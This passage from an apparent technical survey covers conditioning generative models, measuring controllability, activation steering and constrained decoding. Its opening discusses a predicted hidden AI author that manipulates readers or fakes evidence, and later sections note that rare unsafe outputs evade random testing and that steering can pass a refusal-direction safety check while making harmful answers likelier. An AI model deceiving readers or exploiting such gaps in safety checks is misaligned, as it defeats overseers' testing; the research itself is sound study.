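Two further proposals allow for the possibility that the author is an AI. One is to condition on a world where developers build AI by a safer method, but the user must then know which methods are safer. The other is to accept only proofs that a computer can check. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to help little, because very few of the outputs people want from a powerful AI can be written as such proofs, and a text that passes the check might still manipulate a human reader.

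They also consider asking for less. A user could try increasingly improbable conditions and stop when the outputs no longer improve, because going further adds risk without benefit. They hope that careful conditions can elicit work as good as the best that any conceivable group of humans could produce. An AI author becomes the natural explanation for anything better, and they think that getting it would require other methods.

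Predictions that influence their own accuracy are a separate problem. If investors trust a model that predicts a fall in a share price, they may sell and cause the fall. A model that takes this effect into account could favour self-fulfilling predictions. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* discusses training a model only on outcomes that its predictions cannot affect, such as texts that already exist, though this would exclude training on human feedback.

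Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning on a world in which a random number generator tells people to ignore the model's output. Other AI systems in that world might still predict the output and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conclude that users would probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI systems. That condition is stricter than one that excludes only malign systems, and a hidden AI could fake the evidence for it too.

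## Measuring whether inputs control the output

Most users control a model by changing the prompt. As explained in the previous section, a prompt that describes a requirement does not condition the model on it, so users have to measure whether the prompt works. Two questions from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering changing systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, are useful here: which outputs can the available inputs produce, and can they produce them from every starting point?

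*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) calls a language model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it with probability close to 1 in a limited number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava and colleagues, 2023) studies which tokens a short prompt can make a model produce after a given text. For passages from Wikipedia, prompts of up to ten tokens could elicit the true next token more than 97% of the time. The results also suggest that a suitable prompt can make a model produce a token that would otherwise be improbable.

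### Dialogue as a control system

Users often care about a property of the output, such as its length or formality, more than its exact wording. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to estimate which values of such a property a user can reach. The method only requires running the model, so it works for any model family.

A dialogue begins in a starting state x₀, such as an opening message. At each turn the user supplies an input u, the model generates a new output x, and a function h, called the readout, turns that output into a measurement y:

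xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀) and yₜ = h(xₜ)

Here φ is the model together with its sampling procedure. The readout may be a program that counts characters or a classifier that scores formality.

The reachable set of a starting state contains every measurement that some sequence of allowed inputs can produce from that state after t turns. A model is controllable on a set of measurements if all of them are reachable from every starting state. A few starting states with small reachable sets could exclude almost every measurement, so Cheng and colleagues also define the α-controllable set, which contains the measurements reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting states.

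In one example, a user asks for sentences of different lengths after one of four openings. Lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four openings, though not always the same three. These lengths form the α-controllable set for α = 0.25.

For a continuous measurement, the tester chooses a tolerance and divides the range into bins of that width. With a tolerance of 0.1, a formality score between 0 and 1 has ten bins.

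### How many samples the estimates need

To estimate the reachable set of one starting state, the tester draws inputs at random from a chosen distribution, runs the dialogues and records the measurements. An outcome counts as reachable only if this procedure produces it with probability at least p. If there are N possible outcomes, the sample will include every outcome that counts, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the number of dialogues m satisfies

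m ≥ max( N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p) )

The proof extends the reasoning behind the 3/n rule to N outcomes. The chance of missing at least one outcome is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, and requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the formula. For two outcomes ("safe" and "unsafe"), with δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the right-hand side is 367.04, so the tester needs 368 dialogues.

Cheng and colleagues checked this theorem on the formality of texts generated by Gemma3-4B, a small language model. The formula required 104 samples, but about 40 were enough in repeated trials.

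To estimate the controllable set, the tester picks k starting states at random, estimates the reachable set of each and keeps only the outcomes that appear in all of them. An outcome that fewer than 1 − α of starting states can reach should survive this with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. The second theorem therefore requires

k ≥ ln(ε · δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

The parameter ε is the limit on the total weight of outcomes kept by mistake, and δ_C is the allowed chance of exceeding it. An outcome's weight is the share of starting states that can reach it. With ε = δ_C = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the tester needs 57 starting states.

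Together, these two calculations give about 5% confidence, not 95%. If δ_R is the error probability for each reachable set, the overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ, which is 0.95⁵⁸ when both error probabilities are 0.05 and there are k = 57 starting states. One way to reach 95% is to use 64 starting states with about 850 dialogues each, or roughly 54,000 dialogues in total. The GenCtrl software searches for the combination that needs the fewest dialogues.

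### What the guarantee leaves open

The estimated set can leave out outcomes that belong in the α-controllable set, although Cheng and colleagues write that it cannot. In their example with four openings, if each of the four lengths is unreachable from a different opening, no length appears in all four reachable sets, and the estimate is empty. An outcome reachable from 95% of starting states has only about a 5% chance of being reachable from all 57 states in a sample. A small estimated set may therefore reflect a few unusual starting states.

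The estimate can also include outcomes slightly too rare to meet the definition. The proof assumes that a sampled reachable set contains nothing rarer than p. But when p is 0.01, a sample of 368 dialogues will contain an outcome with probability 0.009 about 96% of the time.

Rare outcomes are a greater concern for safety. Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into safe and unsafe when a finer division would need too many samples. If a model gives an unsafe reply in one dialogue out of 1,000, a test of 368 dialogues will miss it about 69% of the time. This miss is not an error under the theorem, because the outcome is rarer than p. In the experiments, p was 0.05. Lowering it to one in a million would require about 3.7 million dialogues for each starting state.

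An unsafe output can still be possible when p is very small, because p measures how often the tester's random inputs lead to it. If one prompt in a billion always produces an unsafe reply, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a user who knows that prompt can get the reply at will. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not extend to a different distribution of inputs or starting states, or to a different readout.

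### Formality and other simple requests

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three language models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, all with greedy decoding) for a story with a given formality between 0% and 100%. Another language model wrote the conversation openings that served as starting states. The first request contained either no examples or five short texts labelled with their formality. If the story's formality was wrong, the next message stated whether it was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. Each dialogue had up to five turns.

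Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable after five turns, and all tended to write too formally. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B could not. For the two successful models, one turn with examples worked better than five turns of feedback without them. The opposite was true for SmolLM3-3B.

Although the feedback included exact scores, it often made the models overshoot the target, and in other cases it had hardly any effect. Asked for 96.31% formality, Qwen3-4B wrote a text that scored 99.72%. Its later versions told the reader to proceed to a designated location "at once", "immediately" and "without delay", and every version scored above 99.6%.

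Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, users could reach steadily more of the formality range as model size increased. Agreement between the requested and actual formality also improved with size, but mostly among the smaller models. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, which is only modestly better than chance, since two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 on average.

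Success on one task did not predict success on another. Qwen3-4B had done best on formality, but when Cheng and colleagues asked for sentences with a given average word length, users could reach 7% of the range with it, compared with 18% with SmolLM3-3B and 61% with Gemma3-4B. For difficult requests, Qwen3-4B tended to produce stock sentences such as the quick brown fox pangram.

In one test, image models were asked for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background, for 80 kinds of object, and an object detector counted the results. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. Guessing at random would give an average error of about 7. The errors varied widely between kinds of object, and the detector may have caused some of them by miscounting.

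### Reaching an output and getting the one requested

An output can be reachable even if requesting it does not work. If a model's formality level were random and unaffected by the request, it would eventually produce every score, so its controllable set would be complete. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure how closely the output follows the request, using the average error and the correlation between the requested and measured values. They call this calibration, but it is different from the calibration of probabilities in the theorems on hallucination.

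A model can produce a full range of outputs without letting users choose among them. The image models FLUX-s and SDXL produced the whole range of saturation levels (colour intensity), but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1, so users could not reliably get a pale image by asking for one. By contrast, SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, although it was not fully controllable because its success depended on how the conversation began.

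Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, study the same distinction with human users. They divide a user's loss into two parts:

best possible result − user's result = (best possible result − model's best result) + (model's best result − user's result)

The first difference on the right is the producibility gap, and the second is the steerability gap. To isolate the steerability gap, they showed a participant an image that a model had generated and asked the participant to reproduce it by prompting the same model. The model had already produced the target, so any failure to reproduce it was due to steering.

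The study covered ten image models, 554 target images and 277 participants, who had five attempts at each target. Other people rated the results as unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Poor descriptions were only part of the problem, because raters thought 54% of the first prompts described the target better than they described the image the model made.

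Much of the participants' improvement came from having more attempts. Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each participant's first prompt without seeing any images. When the model had as many attempts as the participants, its best rewrites achieved 52% of the participants' improvement. With 20 rewrites, the best achieved 87%.

In a smaller study, participants prompted five language models to rewrite a news headline so that it matched a target, without using words that appeared only in the target. Raters were very satisfied with just 17% of the results. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

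A model that can produce only one output has no steerability gap. When Vafa and colleagues limited an image model to fewer random seeds, it became easier to steer but could produce fewer of the images people might want. A better interface avoided this trade-off by having participants, after an initial prompt, repeatedly choose between their current image and two variations of it. When reinforcement learning on simulated users set the size of the variations, the images moved more than twice as far towards the target as they did with rewritten prompts.

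### Changes that nobody requested

A model may follow a request but also change something else. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures such side effects when language models rewrite texts. It scores each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and treats the four scores as the coordinates of a point. The requested movement from the original text's point to a target point can then be compared with the movement the rewrite actually produces.

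Suppose a user wants the reading difficulty to rise by 0.3 and the formality to stay the same, but both rise by 0.2. The rise in reading difficulty is 0.1 less than requested, and dividing this shortfall by the requested 0.3 gives a miscalibration of about 0.33. The total movement is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. The side-effect score is the unrequested change in formality divided by this total, 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71.

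Llama-3.3-70B had the best median side-effect score, 0.718, which means that its rewritten texts typically moved about as far in unwanted directions as in the requested one. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had almost as many side effects as smaller ones. When users asked for harder texts without mentioning formality, the texts also became more formal. Errors were larger when requests went against this association, for example by asking for harder but less formal texts.

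More detailed prompts did little to reduce side effects. Generating several versions and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B had a lower median error than any larger model with one attempt. But each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031.

Chang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on a simpler task that involved only reading difficulty and formality. Its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while its side-effect score rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The low starting score is partly misleading because, before this training, the model copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, and unchanged text has no side effects.

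### Activation steering

Prompts are not the only possible inputs. Someone with access to a model's weights can also change its internal activations during generation, one of several forms of control that Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) survey in *When control meets large language models*. The usual method, activation steering, is the one that Angell and colleagues used to make harmful answers more common in their tests. If v is the direction of the difference between the average activations with and without a behaviour, the activation h at a chosen layer becomes

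h′ = h + α · n · v

where n sets a scale suited to the layer and α controls the strength. Unlike a prompt, α can be adjusted continuously.

How well a direction works seems to depend more on how consistent the difference is across training examples than on how large it is. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference and steering success across 50 behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable when the differences for individual training examples point in similar directions.

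*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of controlling two Gemma-2 models, including prompting and retraining. The researchers tried to make the models express up to 500 concepts and measured the effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusals and other properties. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompts written by a language model also caused more side effects overall. This conclusion depends on giving eleven side-effect measures equal weight in the average.

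The table gives some of the results for the smaller Gemma-2 model, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 2. DiffMean is the basic method described above. A-PSR learns its directions by training and adjusts the strength for each token.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance in four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
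| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

A-PSR expresses the concepts most strongly, but its answers address the user's instruction less well. The methods learned their directions from English data. In the other languages, A-PSR and DiffMean affected the concept about as much as in English, but their answers lost more relevance.

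In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects in more detail. They steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another language model score the outputs on 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random direction. Much of the pattern was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers.

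The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A measure of similarity between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot predict opposite effects like these. In tests by Ong and colleagues, similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

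A method that estimates how a steering direction changes as it passes through later layers was more successful. Using only text from the unsteered model, it correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged. A common safety check, which compares a steering direction with the model's direction for refusing requests, did not identify the directions that changed refusals most. A direction that passes this check can still make a model more willing to answer harmful requests.

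## Enforcing constraints while a language model writes

Neither a prompt nor a steering vector guarantees that a language model's output will have a required form. When another program has to read the output, such as a database query or a record in JSON (a standard format for structured data), one missing bracket can make it unusable. Constrained decoding prevents such errors by limiting which tokens the model can choose at each step.

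### Token masking

The most common method is token masking. Suppose the output must be a price with two decimals, such as 7.50. A regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern, can specify this format as one or more digits, then a point, then two digits. Software converts the expression into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads text character by character and is always in one of a fixed number of states.

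| State | Text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A digit |
| 2 | One or more digits | A digit or the point |
| 3 | Digits and the point | A digit |
| 4 | Digits, the point and one decimal | A digit |
| 5 | A complete price | The end of the text |

Before each token, the software looks up the current state and finds every token after which the automaton could still reach state 5. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The model then draws a token, and the automaton moves to its new state. For example, suppose the text so far is "7" and the model gives " dollars" a probability of 0.6, ".5" a probability of 0.3 and "0" a probability of 0.1. The software sets the probability of " dollars" to zero, so the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. If the model draws ".5", the automaton reads two characters and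 moves from state 2 to state 4.

A finite automaton cannot keep track of brackets nested to arbitrary depth, which occur in JSON and program code. For these, developers write a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building valid texts from smaller parts. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes replacing the automaton with an incremental parser, which takes the grammar and the partial text and returns the tokens that may come next. The method needs the model's next-token probabilities, which OpenAI's service did not provide at the time. OpenAI has since built a version of the method into its service.

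Tokens often straddle the boundaries between a grammar's symbols, which complicates software that enforces the grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a tool that saves time by working out in advance which sequences of symbols the tokens can produce. The paper reports that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect outputs.

If the software is correct and the mask is exact, every finished text has the required form, but the model may not finish. State 2 allows any number of digits, so a model could keep writing digits until it reached its length limit. For more complicated conditions, there may be no quick way to tell whether a partial text still has a valid ending, and a mask that removes only obvious violations can let the model write a partial text that has none.

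Masking also does not make the content true or suitable. The model could write the wrong price in a valid format, and software that checks only the format would accept it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes a wrong answer in a valid format as a more worrying failure than invalid JSON.

### How masking distorts the distribution

In the two-token model from the first section, the output must end in "ok". Both A and B can lead to "ok", so the mask removes neither, and A keeps its probability of 0.9. At the second step, the mask removes "bad", and "ok" becomes certain.

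| Output | Original model | Masking | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ok | 0.009 | 0.9 | 1/11 |
| B ok | 0.090 | 0.1 | 10/11 |

The original model makes "B ok" ten times as likely as "A ok", but masking makes "A ok" nine times as likely as "B ok". The KL divergence from the original model is 4.16 nats for masking, compared with 2.31 nats for the posterior.

The effect also appears in real text. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model might write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. It must then end the word there, although it would normally almost always continue with "age".

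In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) named the problem of avoiding this distortion. They asked the language model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings beginning with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because whenever the model chose 0 as the first digit, the grammar forced it to write 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out a similar case in which the model assigns all the strings equal probability. Masking then produces 00000 half of the time, although its posterior probability is 1/17.

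As the first section explained, sampling from the posterior means multiplying each next-token probability by the chance that text continuing from that token will be valid. Park and colleagues call this chance the expected future grammaticality, c. In the two-token model, c is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B, which gives the correct ratio of 1 to 10. Masking replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero, so it treats a prefix that will almost certainly fail the same as one that will almost certainly succeed.

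Some faster decoders have the same bias. In speculative decoding, a faster model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that, when a grammar mask is applied, a broad class of speculative decoders samples from the masked distribution instead of the posterior. It also gives an exact correction for some simple kinds of grammar, including regular ones.

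### Learning from earlier samples

For a realistic model, nobody can compute c exactly, as the section on conditioning explained. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from the texts it has already generated. It starts with c = 1 for every prefix that could still become valid, so its first text is an ordinary masked sample. It then works backwards through that text and updates c for each prefix:

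c(prefix) = sum over next tokens of P(token | prefix) · c(prefix with that token added)

Forbidden tokens contribute zero. Suppose the first text from the two-token model is "A ok". After this run, the algorithm lowers c(A) to 0.01 because 99% of the probability after A belongs to a forbidden token. On the next run, A has weight 0.009 and B has weight 0.1, so the probability of A falls from 90% to about 8%. After the first run through B, c(B) drops to 0.9 and the distribution is exact.

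The estimates can be too high but never too low, because the algorithm treats a continuation as valid until it detects a violation. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of samples grows, but convergence can be very slow in practice. They drew 2,000 samples from the language model Mistral-7B for each of 36 programming and parsing problems, and on some problems the distribution had barely improved by the end.

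Getting closer to the posterior did not always produce better answers. ASAp and masking solved nearly the same set of problems. For one problem, 1,588 of the 2,000 ASAp samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking, but for another, ASAp had 69 correct samples and masking had 363.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) aims for the same target but uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, the kind of repeated random revision that Dorman and colleagues used to find rare texts.

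### Looking ahead with a companion model

Another way to estimate c is with a simpler model. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which pairs the language model with a hidden Markov model. At each position, a hidden Markov model is in one of h hidden states. It generates a token and then moves to a new state, both with probabilities that depend only on the current state. It writes far worse text than a large language model, but its simple structure allows exact calculations about future tokens.

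The developer first samples many texts from the language model and trains the hidden Markov model to imitate them. The developer does this only once for each language model, whatever constraints users later choose. A finite automaton represents each constraint. For example, an automaton for texts that must contain "gets cold" needs three states, which record whether the text so far ends in "gets", already contains the whole phrase, or neither. Developers can combine automata to require several phrases, a certain number of words, or both.

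Before generation starts, the program computes a table of success probabilities. Let aₜ(z, s) be the chance that a text of n tokens ends up valid if, after t tokens, the hidden Markov model is in state z and the automaton is in state s. At the last position, this is 1 if the automaton accepts the text and 0 if it does not. The program then works backwards:

aₜ(z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(x | z′) · aₜ₊₁(z′, s′)

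The sum covers every next hidden state z′ and every token x, and s′ is the automaton's state after reading x. During generation, the program combines this table with the probabilities of the hidden states given the text so far to estimate c for each possible next token. It then multiplies each estimate by the language model's probability for that token.

The output always satisfies the constraint, even if the estimates of c are poor, because the estimate is zero for any token that makes success impossible. But poor estimates distort the distribution over valid texts. If the companion model estimated c(A) as 0.02 instead of 0.01 in the two-token example, A's probability would be 1/6 instead of 1/11.

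Zhang and colleagues illustrate how Ctrl-G differs from masking with a sentence that must end in "in the park". A masking tool produced an unrelated fragment with the phrase added at the end. No choice before the last few tokens had made the ending impossible, so the mask had not guided the text until then. Ctrl-G produced a sentence about a man and a woman walking in the park.

In the main test of Ctrl-G, models had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, using certain phrases, a certain number of words, or both. Ctrl-G used TULU2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states, trained on 5 million samples. The baselines were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received the constraints as instructions. Every method generated 128 candidates and kept the most probable. Human judges rated the quality of the text from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints.

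| Measure, averaged over the constrained tests | GPT-4 | Ctrl-G |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that met the constraints | 57% | 100% |
| Continuations that also scored above 3 for quality | 56% | 92% |
| Insertions that met the constraints | 36% | 100% |
| Insertions that also scored above 3 for quality | 24% | 79% |

GPT-4's continuations were better written, with an average rating of 4.40 compared with 4.08 for Ctrl-G. Today's models follow instructions better than these did, so the gap in the table may have narrowed, but instructions alone still don't guarantee that a model will satisfy a constraint.

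The computation takes time proportional to n·m·h², where m is the number of transitions in the automaton. The extra time per token therefore does not depend on the length of the text, but it grows with the complexity of the constraint, which makes very large automata impractical. Many conditions, such as whether a program runs without errors, also have no convenient automaton.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

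A sampler can also avoid predicting c by generating several texts at once and correcting the bias along the way. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed this for language models. The method takes about as much computation as beam search, a common method that keeps several promising texts as it writes. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach for code and other formal texts.

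The algorithm keeps N partial texts, called particles, and gives each a starting weight of 1. It repeats three steps until all of them are complete:

1. Extend each particle by one token, using an ordinary mask.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens before rescaling.
3. Draw N particles from the current set in proportion to their weights, and reset the weights to be equal. Some particles disappear and others continue as several copies.

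In practice, Loula and colleagues carry out the third step only when a few particles hold most of the weight.

In the two-token model, the mask allows both first tokens, so the weights stay at 1. At the second step, it allows only "ok", which has probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. These probabilities become the weights. Out of 1,000 particles, about 900 begin with A and have a total weight of 900 × 0.01 = 9. The other 100 begin with B and have a total weight of 100 × 0.9 = 90. Drawing a particle by weight therefore gives "A ok" and "B ok" in the ratio 1 to 10, as in the posterior.

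With few particles, the correction is incomplete. About 35% of runs with ten particles would contain no B, and reweighting cannot add a text that no particle contains. Without resampling, the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the posterior and the masked distribution. Resampling during generation often greatly reduces this number because it drops unpromising texts early.

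The weights can also include checks that are too slow for a mask, which has to test every token in the vocabulary. A particle needs only one test, on the text it contains. For example, Loula and colleagues ran partial Python programs on a test case and gave a weight of zero to any that caused an error.

They used ten particles and, for the tasks in the table, versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In goal inference, the model had to translate a description of a goal into a planning language, and the slow check simulated a plan. In the SQL task, it had to turn questions into database queries, and a check tested whether the columns belonged to the right tables. In the third task, it had to write formulas for drug-like molecules, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1 for drug-likeness. The results for the other tasks are the share of correct answers.

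| Method | Goal inference | SQL queries | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.531 | 0.132 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.559 | 0.189 |
| Grammar mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.228 |
| Grammar mask and slow check at the end | 0.289 | 0.581 | 0.392 |
| Full sequential Monte Carlo | 0.419 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

On a fourth task, Python for data science, the full method raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.213 to 0.407. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

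Correcting the distortion from masking accounts for only a small part of these gains. The weights alone made no significant difference to goal inference and added about four points on each of the other two tasks. The slow checks and the resampling contributed more. Loula and colleagues suggest that the distortion may be less severe for formal languages than for ordinary prose.

### Checking only a few tokens

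For many constraints, even computing the mask is slow. A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, and if the constraint is an arbitrary program, the software has to run that program on each of them at every step. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this with adaptive rejection sampling, which draws a token from the model and checks it. If the token breaks the constraint, the algorithm rules it out and draws again from the rest. This gives the same distribution as masking but usually takes only two or three checks per step, because the model's most likely tokens are usually valid.

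Sequential Monte Carlo also needs the total probability of the allowed tokens, Z, which this shortcut does not reveal. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it by continuing the procedure after the first valid token until it finds a valid token a second time, which may be the same one again. The estimate is

Ẑ = (1 − ψ) / (r + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and r is the number of rejections in both rounds. After A in the two-token model, Z is 0.01. In 99% of cases, the algorithm first draws "bad" and rejects it, so ψ is 0.99, r is 1 and the estimate is 0.005. In the remaining 1% it draws "ok" at once, and the estimate is nearly always 0.5 and occasionally 1. The average is exactly 0.01. After B, the same procedure averages 0.9, so the 1 to 10 ratio survives in the average weights.

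The table gives accuracy and average seconds per example. In the second row, the model had to write JSON documents that follow a given schema, which specifies the fields a record must have. For pattern matching, it had to write strings with features that a finite automaton cannot fully describe. Two of the tasks also appear in the previous table, but with somewhat different set-ups.

| Task | Model alone | Masked distribution | Ten finished texts, invalid ones discarded | Sequential Monte Carlo, five particles |
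|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 0.530 (0.8 s) | 0.569 (1.1 s) | 0.600 (2.8 s) | 0.608 (5.3 s) |
| JSON | 0.683 (2.4 s) | 0.781 (3.8 s) | 0.845 (6.2 s) | 0.903 (10.5 s) |
| Goal inference | 0.032 (1.1 s) | 0.180 (0.8 s) | 0.205 (4.6 s) | 0.528 (2.6 s) |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 (0.1 s) | 0.993 (0.1 s) | 0.781 (0.3 s) | 0.990 (0.4 s) |

On pattern matching, checking the whole vocabulary took 6.9 seconds per example, about 50 times as long as adaptive rejection sampling. The weights helped most on goal inference and added nothing on pattern matching, where the mask was exact and already almost always succeeded. In the JSON test, the checker could detect some violations only in a finished document, so samples from the masked distribution were valid only 78% of the time.

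For SQL, generating ten complete queries and discarding the invalid ones was about as accurate as sequential Monte Carlo and took half the time. A later section covers such filters. All of these runs used unoptimised Python code, so the times are only a rough guide. Another option is to train the model to suit its grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that, on two of its three tasks, a trained model that always picks the most probable allowed token did at least as well as sequential Monte Carlo, which used ten times as much generation.

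### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

A required format might make it harder for a model to work out the right answer, even when the grammar allows that answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Let Me Speak Freely?* on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark), on joining the last letters of several words, and on tracking objects as people swap them. They compared ordinary text with a prompt that asked for a format such as JSON, and with JSON mode, which forces the output to be valid JSON. In most cases, stricter formats lowered accuracy on these reasoning tasks.

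Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. The results for GPT-4o mini also suggest that masking is not the main cause. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 94.6% in ordinary text and 87.2% when the prompt only asked for a format. It was 87.0% in JSON mode, but 91.7% with a newer, stricter setting that enforces a whole schema. On the last-letter task, the model scored 86.1% with that setting and 83.1% in ordinary text.

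On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat the other formats, and it made Gemini 1.5 Flash markedly better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented some mistakes.

Theory also gives a reason to expect harm from some grammars. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) consider a grammar that allows only "yes" or "no", so the model has to answer with its first token, after a fixed number of layers of computation. They prove that such a model cannot decide, for every directed graph, whether a path leads from one given point to another, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NL are the same, which researchers believe they are not. A model that can write intermediate steps can solve the problem, because each new token allows more computation.

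The theorem applies to grammars that leave no room for reasoning. CRANE adds that room by letting the model reason in free text and applying the mask only to the parts that must be formal. Banerjee and colleagues report gains of up to 10 percentage points over both masked and unmasked generation on symbolic mathematics and logic problems.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) found that a trigger can activate the mask too early, which can cause a new failure. Its method waits until the model tries to end its text, and only then requires a formatted answer. This adds 5 to 20 tokens and always produces a valid format.

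*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) offers a more quantitative explanation, based on the probability that the model gives to valid tokens. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of Z at a given step, masking moves the distribution −ln Z nats away from the model's own. In the two-token model, this is 4.61 nats after A and 0.11 after B, which averages to the 4.16 nats given earlier. These differences add up over a long text. The paper proposes having the model write an unconstrained draft and then produce the formatted answer with the draft in its context, so that valid tokens are already likely when the mask applies. On GSM8K with a strict JSON format, this raised the share of correct and valid answers from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 49.4% to 73.9% for one with 1.5 billion.

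In the later tests, the harm seems to come mostly from the required format rather than the mask. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that asking for structured output lowered the accuracy of most open-weight models, with or without constrained decoding. Letting the model reason first recovered most of the loss, and recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues tested eleven open models and traced most of the apparent damage to comparisons that used different prompts and output formats. They also found that a constraint can improve reasoning if it forces the model to take useful steps. Zhang and colleagues had seen an early sign of this with Ctrl-G. On 293 mathematics problems where TULU2-7B had failed to use all the given numbers, requiring it to mention them raised its accuracy by 3.4 points, to 28.3%.

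However, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that even optimised constrained decoding substantially slowed generation and lowered the task performance of some small models. On current evidence, the safest design is to let the model reason freely before it gives the formatted answer, especially if the model is small.

### Diffusion language models

All of these methods are designed for models that write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blank positions and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. A mask based on the text so far does not work here, because earlier positions may still be blank, which leaves the automaton's state unknown. Mündler and colleagues extended constrained decoding to such models in 2025.

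*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) relies on the model predicting the blank positions separately in each round. This lets the method account for every path through the automaton without listing all the possible texts, much as Ctrl-G does with its table. The method computes how likely each token is at each position, given that the whole text must be valid, and uses these corrected probabilities to decide which positions to fill first. The calculation applies to one round's predictions, so it does not make the finished texts exact samples from the model's posterior.

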